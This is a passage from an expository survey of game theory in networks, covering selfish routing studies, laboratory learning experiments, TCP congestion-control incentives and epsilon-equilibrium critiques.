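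*On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria* (2023) shows that if a smoothness proof establishes full efficiency, meaning that λ/(1 − μ) equals 1, a family of no-regret algorithms can approach a Nash equilibrium. A weaker bound, such as 5/2, is not enough to guarantee this result.

### When users have private types

A user's route in s* depends on everyone's types, so a user who knows only their own type cannot identify it. *The Price of Anarchy in Games of Incomplete Information* (Roughgarden, 2014) nevertheless extends smoothness bounds to Bayesian equilibria in which users' types are statistically independent. In the proof, a user draws imaginary types for the others from the prior and takes the route that would be optimal with those types. Because types are independent, the imaginary types have the same probabilities as the real ones, whatever the user's own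 type. The bound requires only that users could not gain by choosing a route this way, so they need not do it in practice.

No general extension exists for correlated types, which occur when, for example, everyone tends to have a lot of data to send at the same time.

The condition needs to be slightly stronger if a user's type also determines which strategies are available. *Bayesian Games and the Smoothness Framework* shows that congestion games with users of different sizes meet this stronger condition, so the known bounds for these games still hold when each user's size is private. *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games* (Hartline, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) extends the approach to users with private types who use no-regret learning.

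### Experiments with almost no information

*An experiment on learning with limited information* (Friedman, Shor and colleagues, 2004) tested how people learn in conditions resembling those of an Internet user. *Learning to Respond* (Shor, 2001) describes the part of the experiment in which each subject played alone. Subjects used a slider in a web browser to choose a number from 0 to 100, and saw their payoff every second. They did not know how the payoff depended on their choice, how many players there were or what a reasonable payoff was. They knew that the payoff function might change, but not when.

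This part lasted ten minutes, or 600 rounds. The best choice was initially 40, which gave a payoff of 60. For 56 subjects, the payoff function changed after seven minutes, raising the payoff for choosing 40 to 88. The median subject found the new best choice within 100 seconds. For another 22 subjects, the function changed after five minutes in a way that they could notice only by trying numbers above 45, and they took slightly longer to adapt. Even after finding the best choice, subjects regularly tried the whole range of numbers in irregular bursts.

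People found it much harder to learn when their payoffs depended on what others did. In one game, subjects acted as competing firms choosing how much to produce, with prices falling as output rose. In principle, players can find the equilibrium of this game by repeatedly ruling out any choice that is worse than some other choice no matter what their rivals do. Hart and Mas-Colell list such games among those in which uncoupled rules can succeed, but Friedman and colleagues found little evidence that their subjects converged to the equilibrium.

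When some players could update their choices more often than others, play tended towards the Stackelberg outcome, with the slower player as leader. Being slower can be an advantage. In Su and van der Schaar's example of a shared link, two users each send 1/3 in the Nash equilibrium and get a utility of 0.111. If user 1 rarely changes their rate, user 2 has time to adapt to each new rate. User 1 then learns by trial and error that sending 1/2 works best, because user 2 responds by sending only 1/4. This gives user 1 a utility of 0.125 and user 2 a utility of 0.063.

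Subjects converged much more reliably in a game based on serial cost sharing, the principle behind Shenker's Fair Share. Chen, Razzolini and Turocy (2007) explain that fair queueing in a router corresponds to this rule, whereas a first-come queue corresponds to average cost pricing, which divides the cost in proportion to demand. Under serial cost sharing, players can find the equilibrium by discarding choices whose best possible payoff is below the worst possible payoff of another choice. This helps players who cannot see the others' choices. In other games, a poor choice may look good because the others happened to demand little when the player tried it.

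The advantage shrank as the number of players grew, apparently because one player's experiments changed the others' payoffs and led them to experiment too. Sopher, Friedman and colleagues (2000) concluded in an earlier version of the work, *Asynchronous Learning with Limited Information*, that even when play converges, it may do so too slowly to matter in practice.

Laboratory evidence also favours fair queueing. In an experiment by Chen (2003), serial cost sharing performed better than average cost pricing when subjects had little information and moved at different times. Chen and Khoroshilov (2003) then compared three models of learning with Chen's data. One tracked behaviour well under serial cost sharing, but none did under average cost pricing.

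Chung (2009), in *Evolutionary Solutions and Internet Applications for Algorithmic Game Theory*, studied senders who know nothing about one another's preferences and learn by imitation, with occasional mistakes. She calculated that if mistakes are very rare, ordinary first-come queues lead to heavy congestion nearly all the time in the long run. So does random early detection, in which the router starts discarding packets before the queue is full. With a form of fair queueing, senders nearly always get equal shares and there is no congestion.

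How much people can observe also affects what they learn. Mukherji, Runkle and McCabe (1994), in *An Experimental Study of Learning and Limited Information in Games*, used three-person matching pennies, the same type of game as the one with three radio devices. Average play was consistent with the equilibrium when subjects could see what the others did but lacked full information about payoffs, though not when both kinds of information were limited.

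Subjects who can see their rivals' results may also fail to settle at the equilibrium. In *From Imitation to Collusion*, Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013) ran a 1,200-round production game in which subjects did not know the payoff function but saw everyone's output and profit. By round 50 they were producing far more than in the Nash equilibrium, probably because they copied whoever earned most. Their output began to fall after about 100 rounds and eventually dropped well below the equilibrium level, which raised everyone's profits. Users of a shared link would benefit from similar restraint, but they cannot normally see one another's payoffs.

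## Selfish routing in simulations, cities and laboratories

The 4/3 bound and similar bounds limit how much selfish routing can increase total delay over optimal routing, even in the worst possible network. Measuring the increase in an existing network is difficult because nobody can observe the optimal routing. Researchers have to calculate it from a model or find a substitute, and their choice strongly affects the result.

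### Simulated provider networks

Internet users do not normally choose routes, but an overlay network gives them some choice. Its members relay one another's traffic, so a packet can avoid a slow default route by going through a third computer. In *On Selfish Routing in Internet-Like Environments*, Qiu, Yang and colleagues asked what would happen if all the traffic in a provider network took the fastest route available. They used a large provider's real backbone of about a hundred routers, maps of nine other providers' networks, and some randomly generated networks. They estimated the backbone's traffic from measurements in November 2002 and assigned the same pattern to random locations in the other networks.

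Because simulating users who switch routes one by one would have taken too long, the researchers calculated the equilibrium directly by minimizing a version of Rosenthal's potential for users who each send very little traffic. They compared this equilibrium with the routing that minimizes average delay and with the operator's default routing, which is designed mainly to keep links from filling up.

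Across a tenfold range of loads, the average delay under selfish routing was nearly optimal in most cases and never more than 30% above the optimum. In some well-connected networks it was less than half the delay of default routing. Qiu and colleagues give two reasons for the near-optimal delays. First, provider networks rarely contain Pigou's situation, in which traffic can take either a short link with little capacity or a long link with plenty. Second, operators build networks to carry all their traffic even when a link fails, so only a few links become congested.

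But those few links can become very congested. On the real backbone, the busiest link was almost full under selfish routing even at the lightest load. On the map of the provider Exodus, selfish routing put 40% more load on the busiest link than delay-optimal routing did, and 80% more than default routing did. Delay-optimal routing also crowds the shortest paths, so pursuing low delay causes part of the problem even when routing is not selfish. Operators dislike this congestion because many keep their links less than half full as a reserve for failures.

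The delay figures also make performance look somewhat better than it would be on a real network. In the model, a link can carry more than its capacity, because the delay function becomes a straight line once the link is 99% full. A real link would discard the excess packets, and the average delay does not count these losses.

Selfish traffic did little harm to other traffic. When half the traffic used an overlay and the other half followed the default routes, the default traffic was not much slower than before. It even benefited if the operator had chosen the default routes badly, because the overlay traffic moved away from crowded links. Qiu and colleagues found a similar pattern in a rougher simulation of six connected provider networks. Default routes in that simulation crossed as few networks as possible, whereas real providers also consider what their neighbours charge.

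### When the operator responds

In these simulations the operator's default routes stay fixed. In practice, operators adjust them as traffic changes, which adds a player with different goals to the game. Qiu and colleagues simulated 50 rounds in which the operator optimized its routes for the latest traffic and the overlay users then responded.

The outcome depended on the operator's tools. Under OSPF, a widely used routing protocol, the operator gives each link a weight and traffic takes the path with the lowest total weight. On a map of Sprint's network, adjustments by the operator and the overlay users led to longer delays and fuller links than if either had acted alone. One reason is that traffic always moved after the operator had planned for it. Another is that overlay users can piece together almost any path from shorter ones. The operator can keep them off a link only by giving it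 a weight so high that even traffic between its two ends goes another way, which leaves the link's capacity unused.

The results were much better with MPLS, a technology that lets an operator divide the traffic between two points among several paths in any proportions. Congestion was close to what the operator could have achieved without selfish users, and delays were only slightly longer than what users could have achieved without the operator's adjustments. But the simulated operator knew the traffic exactly, and for a large network the calculation could involve millions of unknowns, too many for the software of the time.

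### Singapore's journey to school

The best-known field study, *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017), used data from Singapore's National Science Experiment. Tens of thousands of students carried a sensor that recorded their location every 13 seconds for up to four days. The study extracted 32,588 morning trips by 15,875 students to 89 schools, then divided the students' total travel time by the total time of the best routes that Google's directions service offered for the same journeys.

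| Google's times for | All students | Car trips only |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday rush hour | 1.11 | 1.40 |
| Quiet Sunday morning | 1.22 | 1.94 |

For public transport the ratio was about 1. Monnot and colleagues concluded that the price of anarchy in Singapore lay between 1.11 and 1.22.

But the price of anarchy compares actual traffic with the best plan for everyone together, whereas Google finds the fastest route for one traveller and takes everyone else's traffic as given. In Pigou's network, these two comparisons give very different results:

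| Traffic in Pigou's network | Average delay | Divided by the optimum | Divided by the fastest route in the same traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium, all on the lower link | 1 | 1.33 | 1 |
| Optimum, half on each link | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 |

In equilibrium everyone is on a fastest route, so the last ratio is 1 however inefficient the network is. At the optimum it is 1.5, because any single user could have a delay of 1/2 by taking the lower link. The rush-hour ratio therefore measures how far travellers are from their own fastest routes, and is neither a price of anarchy nor a lower bound on one.

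The Sunday ratio is better justified because it is an upper limit on the inefficiency. No planner could get the students to school faster than they would travel on empty roads, so dividing by that time gives at least as high a ratio as dividing by the true optimum. The limit can be useless, however. In Pigou's network it is infinite, because the lower link takes no time when it is empty.

Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017) keep only this second comparison in the revised version of the study, *Routing Games in the Wild*. They call the ratio the "stress of catastrophe" and present it as an upper bound on the price of anarchy. They explain that finding the true optimum would require knowing every journey in the city and how the delay on every road depends on its traffic. With a stricter estimate of congestion-free travel times, the ratio is 1.34 overall, 1.18 for public transport and 1.86 for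 cars. The journal version, *Routing Games in the Wild* (2022), renames the ratio again, as the "Free-flow Index".

This ratio also includes delays that no choice of routes could avoid, so it is high in a city with too many cars even under optimal routing. Monnot and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the price of anarchy can fall towards 1 as traffic grows and everyone gets stuck.

They also compare the overall figure of 1.34 with 2.151, the worst case for quartic delays, and calculate that the worst case would add 17 minutes to the average trip. But 57% of the students used public transport, which is affected much less by other people's choice of roads, so the relevant figure for selfish routing is the 1.86 for drivers. An average drive on empty roads would take just under 12 minutes, so the gap between 1.86 and 2.151 is only about 3.4 minutes per trip. The car data therefore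 rule out the quartic worst case, but they are consistent with anything from no loss to a loss well above the 4/3 bound.

### Regret among neighbours

Monnot and colleagues also used these data to test more directly whether individual students chose well. They grouped students who lived within about 400 metres of one another, went to the same school by the same type of transport and left within 20 minutes of each other on the same day. A student's regret was the difference between their travel time and that of the fastest student in the group. The median regret was 4 minutes 40 seconds and the mean about 6 minutes, on trips that averaged about 29 minutes. These regret figures exclude the fastest students, whose regret is zero by definition. To cover 95% of students, an ε-equilibrium would need an ε of 22 minutes, which is most of an average trip.

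The revised study calls this measure "imitation-regret". Unlike regret in no-regret learning, it is not averaged over many rounds, so a student can have regret because of bad luck on one day. Suppose two students always take the same road, and each independently takes 25 or 31 minutes with equal probability. On half of days their times differ, and the slower one has a regret of 6 minutes although neither could have chosen better. The measure can also be too low, since it ignores good routes that no neighbour used.

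Chance may explain much of the regret. Monnot and colleagues found 230 groups with the same members on at least two days, and in 113 of them the same student was fastest every time. They treat this as a sign of consistency. But for a pair of students observed on two days, chance would produce this result half the time, and 113 out of 230 is 49%. The same result would be stronger evidence of consistency in larger groups.

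The evidence that students had settled into a routine is stronger. Among those who used the same means of transport every day, about 94% also took the same route. One would expect this in equilibrium, but also if students followed their habits without comparing routes.

Some travellers evidently cared about more than travel time. The revised study compares about 1,400 groups that included both car passengers and public transport users. A car was fastest in nearly 80% of them, and public transport users took about eight and a half minutes longer on average than the fastest car. In Singapore, the licence to own a car often costs more than the car itself.

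### Evening traffic around Boston

Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2018) calculated an optimum for the whole system in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, using data from Eastern Massachusetts highways. Their method has four main steps.

1. Estimate the traffic on each road from its capacity and from speeds recorded every minute in 2012.
2. Assume that this traffic is an equilibrium, and find the delay function that comes closest to making it one.
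3. Estimate how many people travel between each pair of places, and adjust these numbers until the model approximately reproduces the observed traffic.
4. Calculate the routing with the lowest total delay for these journeys, and divide the observed total delay by it.

For evening traffic in April 2012, the average ratio was about 1.5 in each of three networks of 8, 22 and 74 nodes. Optimal routing would therefore have cut total travel time by about a third. In the 22-node network, the ratio was close to 1 on some days and above 2.2 on others.

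This is a price of anarchy in the usual sense, but it depends on the model. The second step assumes that drivers are in equilibrium, so the study cannot test whether they are. The last step divides a total based on observed traffic by one based on estimated journeys. If the estimate misses some journeys, the optimum looks too fast and the ratio is too high.

The results give some reason for caution. The 22-node network is part of the 74-node one, yet their daily ratios are not obviously correlated. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the larger network's extra roads, which change the available routes, but errors in the estimates could have the same effect. The fitted delay function also varies with the time of day and the month, although in the model a road's delay should depend only on its traffic. The researchers attribute this variation partly to seasonal travel patterns and partly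 to errors in the data and the model.

Average traffic can also look like an equilibrium when the network never settles. In *The route to chaos in routing games*, learning users keep overshooting as demand grows, but their average traffic on each route equals the equilibrium traffic. Even where the price of anarchy is 1, their average delay in a large population almost always approaches its worst possible value.

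The American and Singaporean results do not conflict, because an average of 1.5 is below the upper limit of 1.86 for Singapore's cars. It is above 4/3, but that is the bound for straight-line delays.

### How the layout of a network matters

Roughgarden's worst case is the same whatever the network's layout, but the layout matters if users ignore long detours, as Benita and colleagues assume.

Suppose no route may take more than twice as long as another on an empty network. Pigou's upper link always takes 1, so the lower one must take at least 1/2 when empty. If the lower link's delay is 1/2 + x/2, everyone still uses it in equilibrium and has a delay of 1. The best plan again sends half the traffic over each link, with an average delay of 7/8. The ratio is 8/7, or 1.143, instead of 4/3.

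More complicated networks can get around the limit. Benita and colleagues construct a long sequence of links in which each link, when empty, takes twice as long as the one before it. Every user chooses between two neighbouring links, so nobody considers a route more than twice as long as the alternative. But the last link, when empty, takes far longer than the first, and the users' combined choices can cause a greater loss than two parallel links could. The worst cases for quartic delays are as follows.

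| Longest route considered, compared with the shortest | Separate routes | Any network |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as long | 1.217 | 1.520 |
| Twice as long | 1.365 | 1.699 |
| No limit | 2.151 | 2.151 |

Roughgarden's theorem covers the last row, where the layout makes no difference. The rows above it are consistent with the theorem because they exclude the networks it relies on. All the figures are worst cases, so a city with an unfavourable layout may still lose much less.

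To see how long a detour people accept, Benita and colleagues reconstructed 449 car journeys from the Singapore data. In nearly 80% of them, the chosen route would have taken less than twice as long as the fastest one if the roads had been empty. A factor of two therefore describes most drivers reasonably well, but the theorem assumes it holds for all of them. The data also show only the routes people took, and drivers may have considered longer ones.

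### Braess's paradox in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments avoid the main difficulty of field studies because the experimenter sets the delays and knows the optimum. In experiments published in 2009, Amnon Rapoport and colleagues had groups of 18 people repeatedly choose routes through a Braess-type network, with and without the extra link. Participants earned less the longer their journey took. As they gained experience with the extra link, their choices converged towards the equilibrium, although this sharply reduced their earnings. Also in 2009, John Morgan, Henrik Orzen and Martin Sefton reported that people's adjustments to similar network changes lowered their payoffs, as the theory predicts.

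Equilibrium is much easier for players to reach with the extra link than without it. Without the link, equilibrium requires nine people on each route. There are 48,620 ways to divide 18 people like this, and individuals have no indication of which route to take. With the link, in the simple version of Braess's network with delays of x, 1 and 0, the new route is a dominant strategy because it replaces a link that always takes 1 with one that takes at most 1. Players can therefore choose it without predicting what anyone else will do. The experiments also showed that people in a group of this size did not manage to stay off the harmful route together, even after many rounds.

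The evidence from real roads is less direct. Monnot and colleagues say the paradox is prevalent in real traffic networks and cite a 1983 paper by Steinberg and Zangwill, but that paper is a mathematical analysis of when the paradox occurs, not a set of measurements.

### From roads to data networks

In road studies, most people had stable habits when choosing routes, and many accepted a slower journey. Neither finding necessarily applies to overlay software, which can measure delays continually and switch routes within seconds. Such software might find faster routes more reliably than commuters do, but many copies could also move to the same empty link at once.

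The measured ratios do not carry over between road and provider networks either. Qiu and colleagues also applied a standard road delay function to the provider's backbone, and selfish routing remained close to optimal. This suggests that the low losses in their simulations were due mainly to the backbone's layout and spare capacity, which a city's road network may lack. A ratio of 1.5 on the highways around Boston is therefore no reason to expect a similar loss in a provider network. The backbone simulations are more relevant, but their traffic data date from 2002 and 2003, and they assume an equilibrium without showing that users would reach it.

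The routing game fixes the amount of traffic and lets users choose only where it goes. Qiu and colleagues point out that users could in practice also choose how fast they send data, but they did not study the two choices together.

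## Near-rational users and the congestion collapse that did not happen

Software called the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) decides how fast to send data for web pages, downloads and much else on the Internet. In October 1986, before TCP had congestion control, throughput on a link between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the university campus 400 yards away fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. According to one game-theoretic analysis, selfish users of modern TCP should switch congestion control off, which would probably bring such collapses back. Users have not done so, and researchers disagree about which assumption of the analysis is wrong.

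### How TCP sets its rate

TCP sends data in segments, which the receiver acknowledges. The sender keeps a congestion window, which limits how much unacknowledged data can be in transit. A sender with a window of 20 segments and a round trip of 0.1 seconds sends 200 segments a second. *TCP Congestion Control* (Allman, Paxson and Blanton, 2009) specifies how the window changes.

1. In slow start, the sender begins with two to four segments and adds up to one segment for every acknowledgement of new data. This roughly doubles the window in each round trip.
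2. Once the window passes a threshold, it grows by at most one segment per round trip. This phase is called congestion avoidance.
3. If three duplicate acknowledgements show that a segment is missing, the sender retransmits it and halves the window.
4. If acknowledgements stop arriving and a timer runs out, the sender cuts the window to one segment. It then uses slow start to return to half the earlier level, and congestion avoidance after that.

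A sender with a window of 20 that loses one segment therefore drops to 10 and needs ten round trips to return to 20. A time-out adds several more round trips, plus the wait for the timer.

Allman and colleagues forbid senders to be more aggressive than this, and warn that the Internet depends heavily on correct implementations to avoid congestion collapse. But an ordinary first-come queue does not enforce the rule, and other senders can hardly detect a violation. *Contracts* (2025) explains that a sender does not know how many others share its link. TCP senders in effect agree that each will measure the rate of packet loss and derive a target rate from it. If one sender imitates the combined traffic of three, a rival cannot distinguish it from three real senders, although the rival's fair share is half the link with one other sender and a quarter with three.

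### A game with TCP's settings as strategies

Akella, Seshan and colleagues (2002), in *Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet*, asked what would happen if senders selfishly chose α, the number of segments they add to their window per round trip, and β, the fraction of the window they keep after a loss. The standard values are 1 and 1/2. A sender's utility is its goodput, the data it transfers in a given time, excluding retransmissions.

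A simplified case shows why aggressive settings pay. Suppose all senders have the same round-trip time and lose packets at the same moments, T round trips apart. A sender's window just before a loss, w, then settles where the growth makes up for the cut:

w = βw + αT, so w = αT/(1 − β).

Doubling α doubles the window, and moving β towards 1 increases it without limit. If all senders use the same β, they divide the link in proportion to their values of α. With capacity c, and A standing for the sum of everyone else's α, sender i gets

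uᵢ = c·αᵢ/(αᵢ + A).

This rises with αᵢ whatever the others do, so no finite α is a best response, and the equilibrium exists only in the limit as α goes to infinity. If senders can change only β, it goes to 1, and they never slow down after a loss. Either way, they have abandoned congestion control. The formula does not show the damage, since shares stay the same if everybody multiplies α by ten, but on a real link the senders would then overshoot further and lose more packets.

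These equilibria apply to senders that use selective acknowledgement (SACK), which lets the receiver report exactly which segments arrived. Akella and colleagues found these equilibria very inefficient. The equilibria were reasonably efficient with an older version of TCP called Reno and routers that discard packets only when the queue is full. Reno recovers poorly from several losses in one window and often has to wait for a time-out, so an aggressive sender hurts its own performance. SACK can repair many losses without a time-out, which removes much of this penalty. Akella and colleagues concluded that the earlier Internet could have withstood greedy users but that the Internet of 2002 was vulnerable to them.

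They also found that a remedy can be simpler than fair queueing. It can build on CHOKe, a method in which the router compares each new packet with a random one from the queue and discards both if they belong to the same connection. Heavy senders lose more packets this way, and the router does not need to keep records on each sender.

### Accepting a choice that is almost the best

By 2004, the overwhelming majority of Internet traffic used SACK or NewReno, a variant with similar equilibria, yet congestion collapse had not occurred. Christin and colleagues proposed that users are near-rational, meaning that they do not bother to change their settings for a small gain. They replaced Nash equilibrium with the economist Roy Radner's ε-equilibrium, which lets players pass up gains of at most ε.

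Suppose n senders all use the standard α of 1, and one of them considers raising it by K. Its share would rise from c/n to c(1 + K)/(n + K), a gain of

c(1 + K)/(n + K) − c/n = (cK/n) · (n − 1)/(n + K).

The last fraction is less than 1, so the gain is always below cK/n. The standard settings are therefore an ε-equilibrium if no sender can raise α by more than K and

ε ≥ cK/n.

Christin and colleagues point out that with many senders, this holds even for a small ε. But ε is small here only relative to the whole link. The numbers for 100 senders are as follows.

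| Largest increase in α | Sufficient ε | Actual gain | Gain as a multiple of the sender's own share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01c | 0.0098c | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.1c | 0.09c | 9 |
| 100 | c | 0.495c | 49.5 |

Even in the first row, the sender almost doubles its speed, from 10 to 19.8 megabits per second on a link of 1,000. A user who ignores this is giving up a substantial gain. Having more users on the link does not make the gain less tempting, because the last column approaches K as n grows. If the operator adds capacity in proportion to the number of users, the gain in megabits per second does not shrink either.

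The limit K also needs a justification, since anyone who can edit the software to set α to 2 can as easily set it to 200. Christin and colleagues suggest that users know too little about the network to find the best setting at once, so they try small changes. But a user who profits from one small change has reason to try another. Suppose all 100 senders keep raising α in steps of 1 as long as the next step would gain a sender more than 0.001c. They stop only when everyone has reached 10, because each step gains a sender less as the others become more aggressive. The concept therefore fits aggressive senders at least as well as restrained ones, and does not explain why the Internet ended up with restrained ones.

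### Switching costs and software defaults

Another explanation is that changing TCP's settings is too difficult for most people. Akella and colleagues had suggested this, and Christin and colleagues count the effort as part of ε, but it could equally well be part of the user's utility. Someone who would have to modify an operating system to gain 10 megabits per second may be perfectly rational to leave it alone, and the standard settings are then an ordinary Nash equilibrium. If effort is the obstacle, people should start to cheat when cheating becomes easy, whereas users who are indifferent to gains of this size should carry on as before.

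Download software such as FlashGet made cheating easy by opening several TCP connections at once, and Zhang, Towsley and Gong (2005) observed in *TCP Connection Game* that more and more people were using it. Each connection obeys the standard rules, but a user who opens two connections while 99 others open one each gets 2/101 of the link, the same share as if they had raised α to 2. The popularity of such software suggests that many users do care about gains of this size.

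The Internet survived this too, which raises a new puzzle. In the simplest version of their game, Zhang and colleagues assume that users care only about goodput, so everyone opens as many connections as they can. The paper measures the harm by the total rate at which users must send to keep a link of capacity c full. If a fraction p of packets is lost, that rate is c/(1 − p), so going from 2% to 51% loss doubles it. As the maximum number of connections rises, p approaches 1 and the price of anarchy grows without limit. This happens even with Reno, whose equilibria Akella and colleagues had found fairly efficient when senders could change only α and β.

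The result changes if sending carries a penalty. Suppose a user's utility is their goodput minus k times their sending rate, with k between 0 and 1. The penalty may stand for the user's own resources or for some concern about the network. No user will then open connections that add more penalty than goodput, so at equilibrium at least a fraction k of packets must get through. With k at 0.5, users send at most twice what the link can carry. This assumes that the link is not already overloaded when everyone has one connection. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such penalties may partly explain the absence of a collapse. This explanation changes the users' utility function but still assumes that they maximize it exactly.

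A person downloading a file also does not control α or β, because the sender is the website's server. The receiver can still cheat by acknowledging a single segment in many small pieces, since a sender that counts acknowledgements will enlarge its window for each one. Allman and colleagues describe this trick and recommend that senders count the bytes acknowledged instead, which defeats it.

Most people never make any of these choices. *The Internet as a Complex System* describes protocols as automated assistants whose fixed behaviour keeps the network orderly without depending on human whims. Operating system makers decide what that behaviour is. *CUBIC for Fast and Long-Distance Networks*, by Xu, Ha and colleagues, specifies the algorithm that Linux, Windows and Apple systems now use by default. Linux had made CUBIC's predecessor the default in 2005. CUBIC spread because these systems adopted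 it, and the Internet's standards body approved it as a standard only after long experience with it.

CUBIC keeps 70% of its window after a loss, compared with Reno's 50%. On short or slow paths, it compensates by growing more slowly than Reno at first, at about 0.53 segments per round trip, which gives it roughly the same average window. On fast, long-distance paths, it can grow much faster than the older rules allowed. The makers have become more aggressive where Reno left capacity unused, while trying to share capacity fairly elsewhere.

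Software makers also have less to gain from greed than a single user does. Suppose one maker's software runs a third of the connections on a link and doubles α for all of them. Their combined share of the link rises from a third to a half, so each gains 50%, compared with 98% for a single connection that doubles α among 100. A maker whose software ran every connection would gain nothing. A 50% gain is still considerable, so the weaker incentive cannot by itself explain the makers' restraint. They may also worry about complaints, or about rivals doing the same in response. Operators of large websites do choose their own algorithms, which makes them more like the players in the theory.

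### Traffic that rarely competes

Perhaps aggressive settings would gain most users very little in the first place. Brown, Kothari and colleagues (2023), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying About CCA Contention*, propose that competition between congestion control algorithms seldom determines how much capacity a connection gets. Such competition requires two long transfers that share a link, fill it and wait in the same queue. They give several reasons why this may be uncommon:

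- Many providers enlarge the links between networks before they are more than 60–70% full.
- Providers often limit each customer to the speed they paid for, and may keep customers' traffic apart.
- Most transfers are so short that they finish before congestion control has any effect.
- Most bytes belong to video, which needs only a limited rate. Even streamed video games use only 20–30 megabits per second.

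Brown and colleagues looked for competition in about 9,900 speed tests from June 2023. They discarded 5,761 with too few measurements. The sending application or the receiver had limited the speed in 4,008 of the remaining 4,133, and another 90 appeared to use mobile networks, which separate their customers' traffic. That left 35 tests in which other traffic might have determined the speed, and most of these ran at a fairly steady rate.

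This evidence is weak because the researchers excluded any test that the application or receiver had limited, even briefly, and some of those tests may also have faced competition. They call their idea a hypothesis and say that such data cannot settle it. Philip and colleagues also found services that take much more than an equal share of a congested link, so competition matters in some places.

If the hypothesis is right, the absence of collapse need not mean that users are near-rational. A sender that already gets all the capacity it can use gains nothing by raising α, so even a fully rational one could leave it at 1. Collapse would still be possible, because many short transfers can overload a link even if their algorithms hardly interact, as Brown and colleagues note. Providers prevent this mainly by rerouting traffic and adding capacity.

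### Who will be the weakest target?

Christin and colleagues apply ε-equilibrium to two other games. In one, an attacker breaks into the computer with the weakest security to use it as a base for a larger attack. Each of n users chooses a security level s between 0 and P and pays s for it. The user with the lowest level, or every user tied for lowest, loses P instead. Users can see one another's levels.

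The only pure Nash equilibrium is for everyone to choose P, because at any other combination somebody can gain by moving. If any of the others is below P, a victim can escape for less than P by moving just above the lowest of them. If all the others are at P, the victim cannot gain, but any of the others can save money by moving down to a point still above the victim.

Christin and colleagues contrast this with measurements of real networks, where security varies widely. They treat high security for all as a potentially desirable outcome that imperfect users fail to reach. In the game, however, it is the worst possible outcome, because every user spends as much as a victim would lose. If one user spent nothing and the rest spent next to nothing, the total cost would be little more than P instead of nP.

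To explain the variation, they let users choose their levels at random and look for an ε-equilibrium. They use a distribution in which the probability that all n − 1 other users are above s is 1 − s/P. A user who chooses s then expects to pay

P(1 − s/P) + s(s/P) = P − s(1 − s/P).

This is P at either end of the range and 3P/4 in the middle, at s = P/2. So no user can gain more than P/4 by changing strategy, even though the possible levels run from 0 to P.

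This proves only that one particular distribution of levels qualifies. With two users, that distribution is uniform, so levels vary widely. With 100 users, the chance that all the others exceed a low level can stay high only if each of them is almost certain to exceed it. About 95% of users then choose a level above 0.99P, and on average fewer than one of the 100 chooses a level below P/2. That looks much more like the Nash equilibrium than like the measurements.

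An even spread among 100 users fails the test. These users would lose 0.51P on average, but any one of them could cut this to 0.055P by choosing a level of about 0.045P, which is usually enough to avoid being last. That user would gain 0.455P, well above P/4.

Other explanations for the variation seem more natural. Christin and colleagues mention that users may not know other users' levels, may think installing updates isn't worth the trouble, or may be gambling. Users also differ in how much they would lose in an attack, but the model assumes the same loss for all. Christin and colleagues acknowledge that the game may be inaccurate and that exact optimization is more plausible for software than for people. They offer the TCP case partly in reply to these objections.

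### Networks that users build themselves

In the remaining game, n nodes store items for one another and decide which links to maintain. A node's cost is

s/n + l·D + r·B + m·k,

where D is its average distance to an item in hops, B is the probability that it has to relay a request between two others, and k is its number of links. The constants s, l, r and m are the costs of storage, of retrieving an item from one hop away, of relaying a request and of maintaining a link.

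Suppose every node has a link to every other. Dropping a link lowers a node's cost by m but raises it by l/n, because one other node is now two hops away instead of one. When m is less than l/n, the fully connected network is therefore the only equilibrium. When m is greater than l/n, a star is an equilibrium, with all links leading to or from a central node. An outer node that added a link to another outer node would lower its cost by l/n but raise it by m.

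Maps of the Internet show neither pattern. Christin and colleagues reply that any network is an ε-equilibrium if m is within ε of l/n, and a Nash equilibrium if m is exactly l/n. But their proofs consider only links that shorten a path from two hops to one. A link between nodes d hops apart shortens that path by d − 1 hops and so saves at least l(d − 1)/n. When m equals l/n and d is 3 or more, this saving is at least twice the link's cost.

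Five nodes in a row provide a counterexample when relaying is free and m equals l/5. The first node is 1, 2, 3 and 4 hops from the others, or 10 in total. If it adds a link to the last node, the distances become 1, 2, 2 and 1, or 6 in total. The first node saves 4l/5 and the link costs it l/5, so its net gain is 3l/5, three times the cost of the link.

The claim does hold at m = l/n, with free relaying, for networks where every node is within two hops of every other. Each new link then shortens only one path, by one hop, and saves exactly what it costs. Dropping a link never saves more than it loses. Many networks meet this condition, but the Internet does not. The lowest-cost paths on the map that Feigenbaum and colleagues used were up to eight hops long. In this model, two nodes eight hops apart would save at least seven times the cost of a link by connecting directly.

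Even within two hops, the version with ε works only if nodes change one link at a time. In a star of 100 nodes where a link costs slightly less than l/n, an outer node that connects to all 98 other outer nodes gains that small difference 98 times. Christin and colleagues also mention limited capacity and payments between networks as reasons for the Internet's shape, neither of which requires users to make mistakes.

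### A large enough ε fits anything

In any game with bounded payoffs, every combination of strategies becomes an ε-equilibrium if ε is large enough. In the TCP game this happens at ε = c. Finding an ε that fits the observed behaviour is therefore not evidence that users are near-rational. That would also require separate evidence of how large a gain people ignore, which Christin and colleagues do not measure in any of their cases. They say they plan to survey users about security.

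Whether a gain is negligible also depends on what it is compared with. A gain of 0.0098c is negligible to the link's operator, but it is nearly as large as the user's own 0.01c. In the security game with 100 users, P/4 is about a quarter of what each user expects to pay.

Near-rationality is more useful as a test of a Nash prediction. If a very small ε admits outcomes far from the equilibrium, a designer should not rely on the equilibrium, since slight carelessness or a small unmodelled cost could lead users to a different outcome. Network formation with m close to l/n is a good example when restricted to networks within two hops. Christin and colleagues similarly suggest that where near-rationality changes the prediction substantially, the game is probably worth describing in more detail.

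### Making costly mistakes rarer

An ε-equilibrium treats all gains below ε alike, and does not predict which of the permitted strategies people will choose. Quantal response equilibrium, which the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, does. Christin and colleagues mention it as an alternative but do not apply it. Players choose at random, but choose better strategies more often. In the most common version, the probability of strategy s is

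e^(λu(s)) / Σ e^(λu(s′)),

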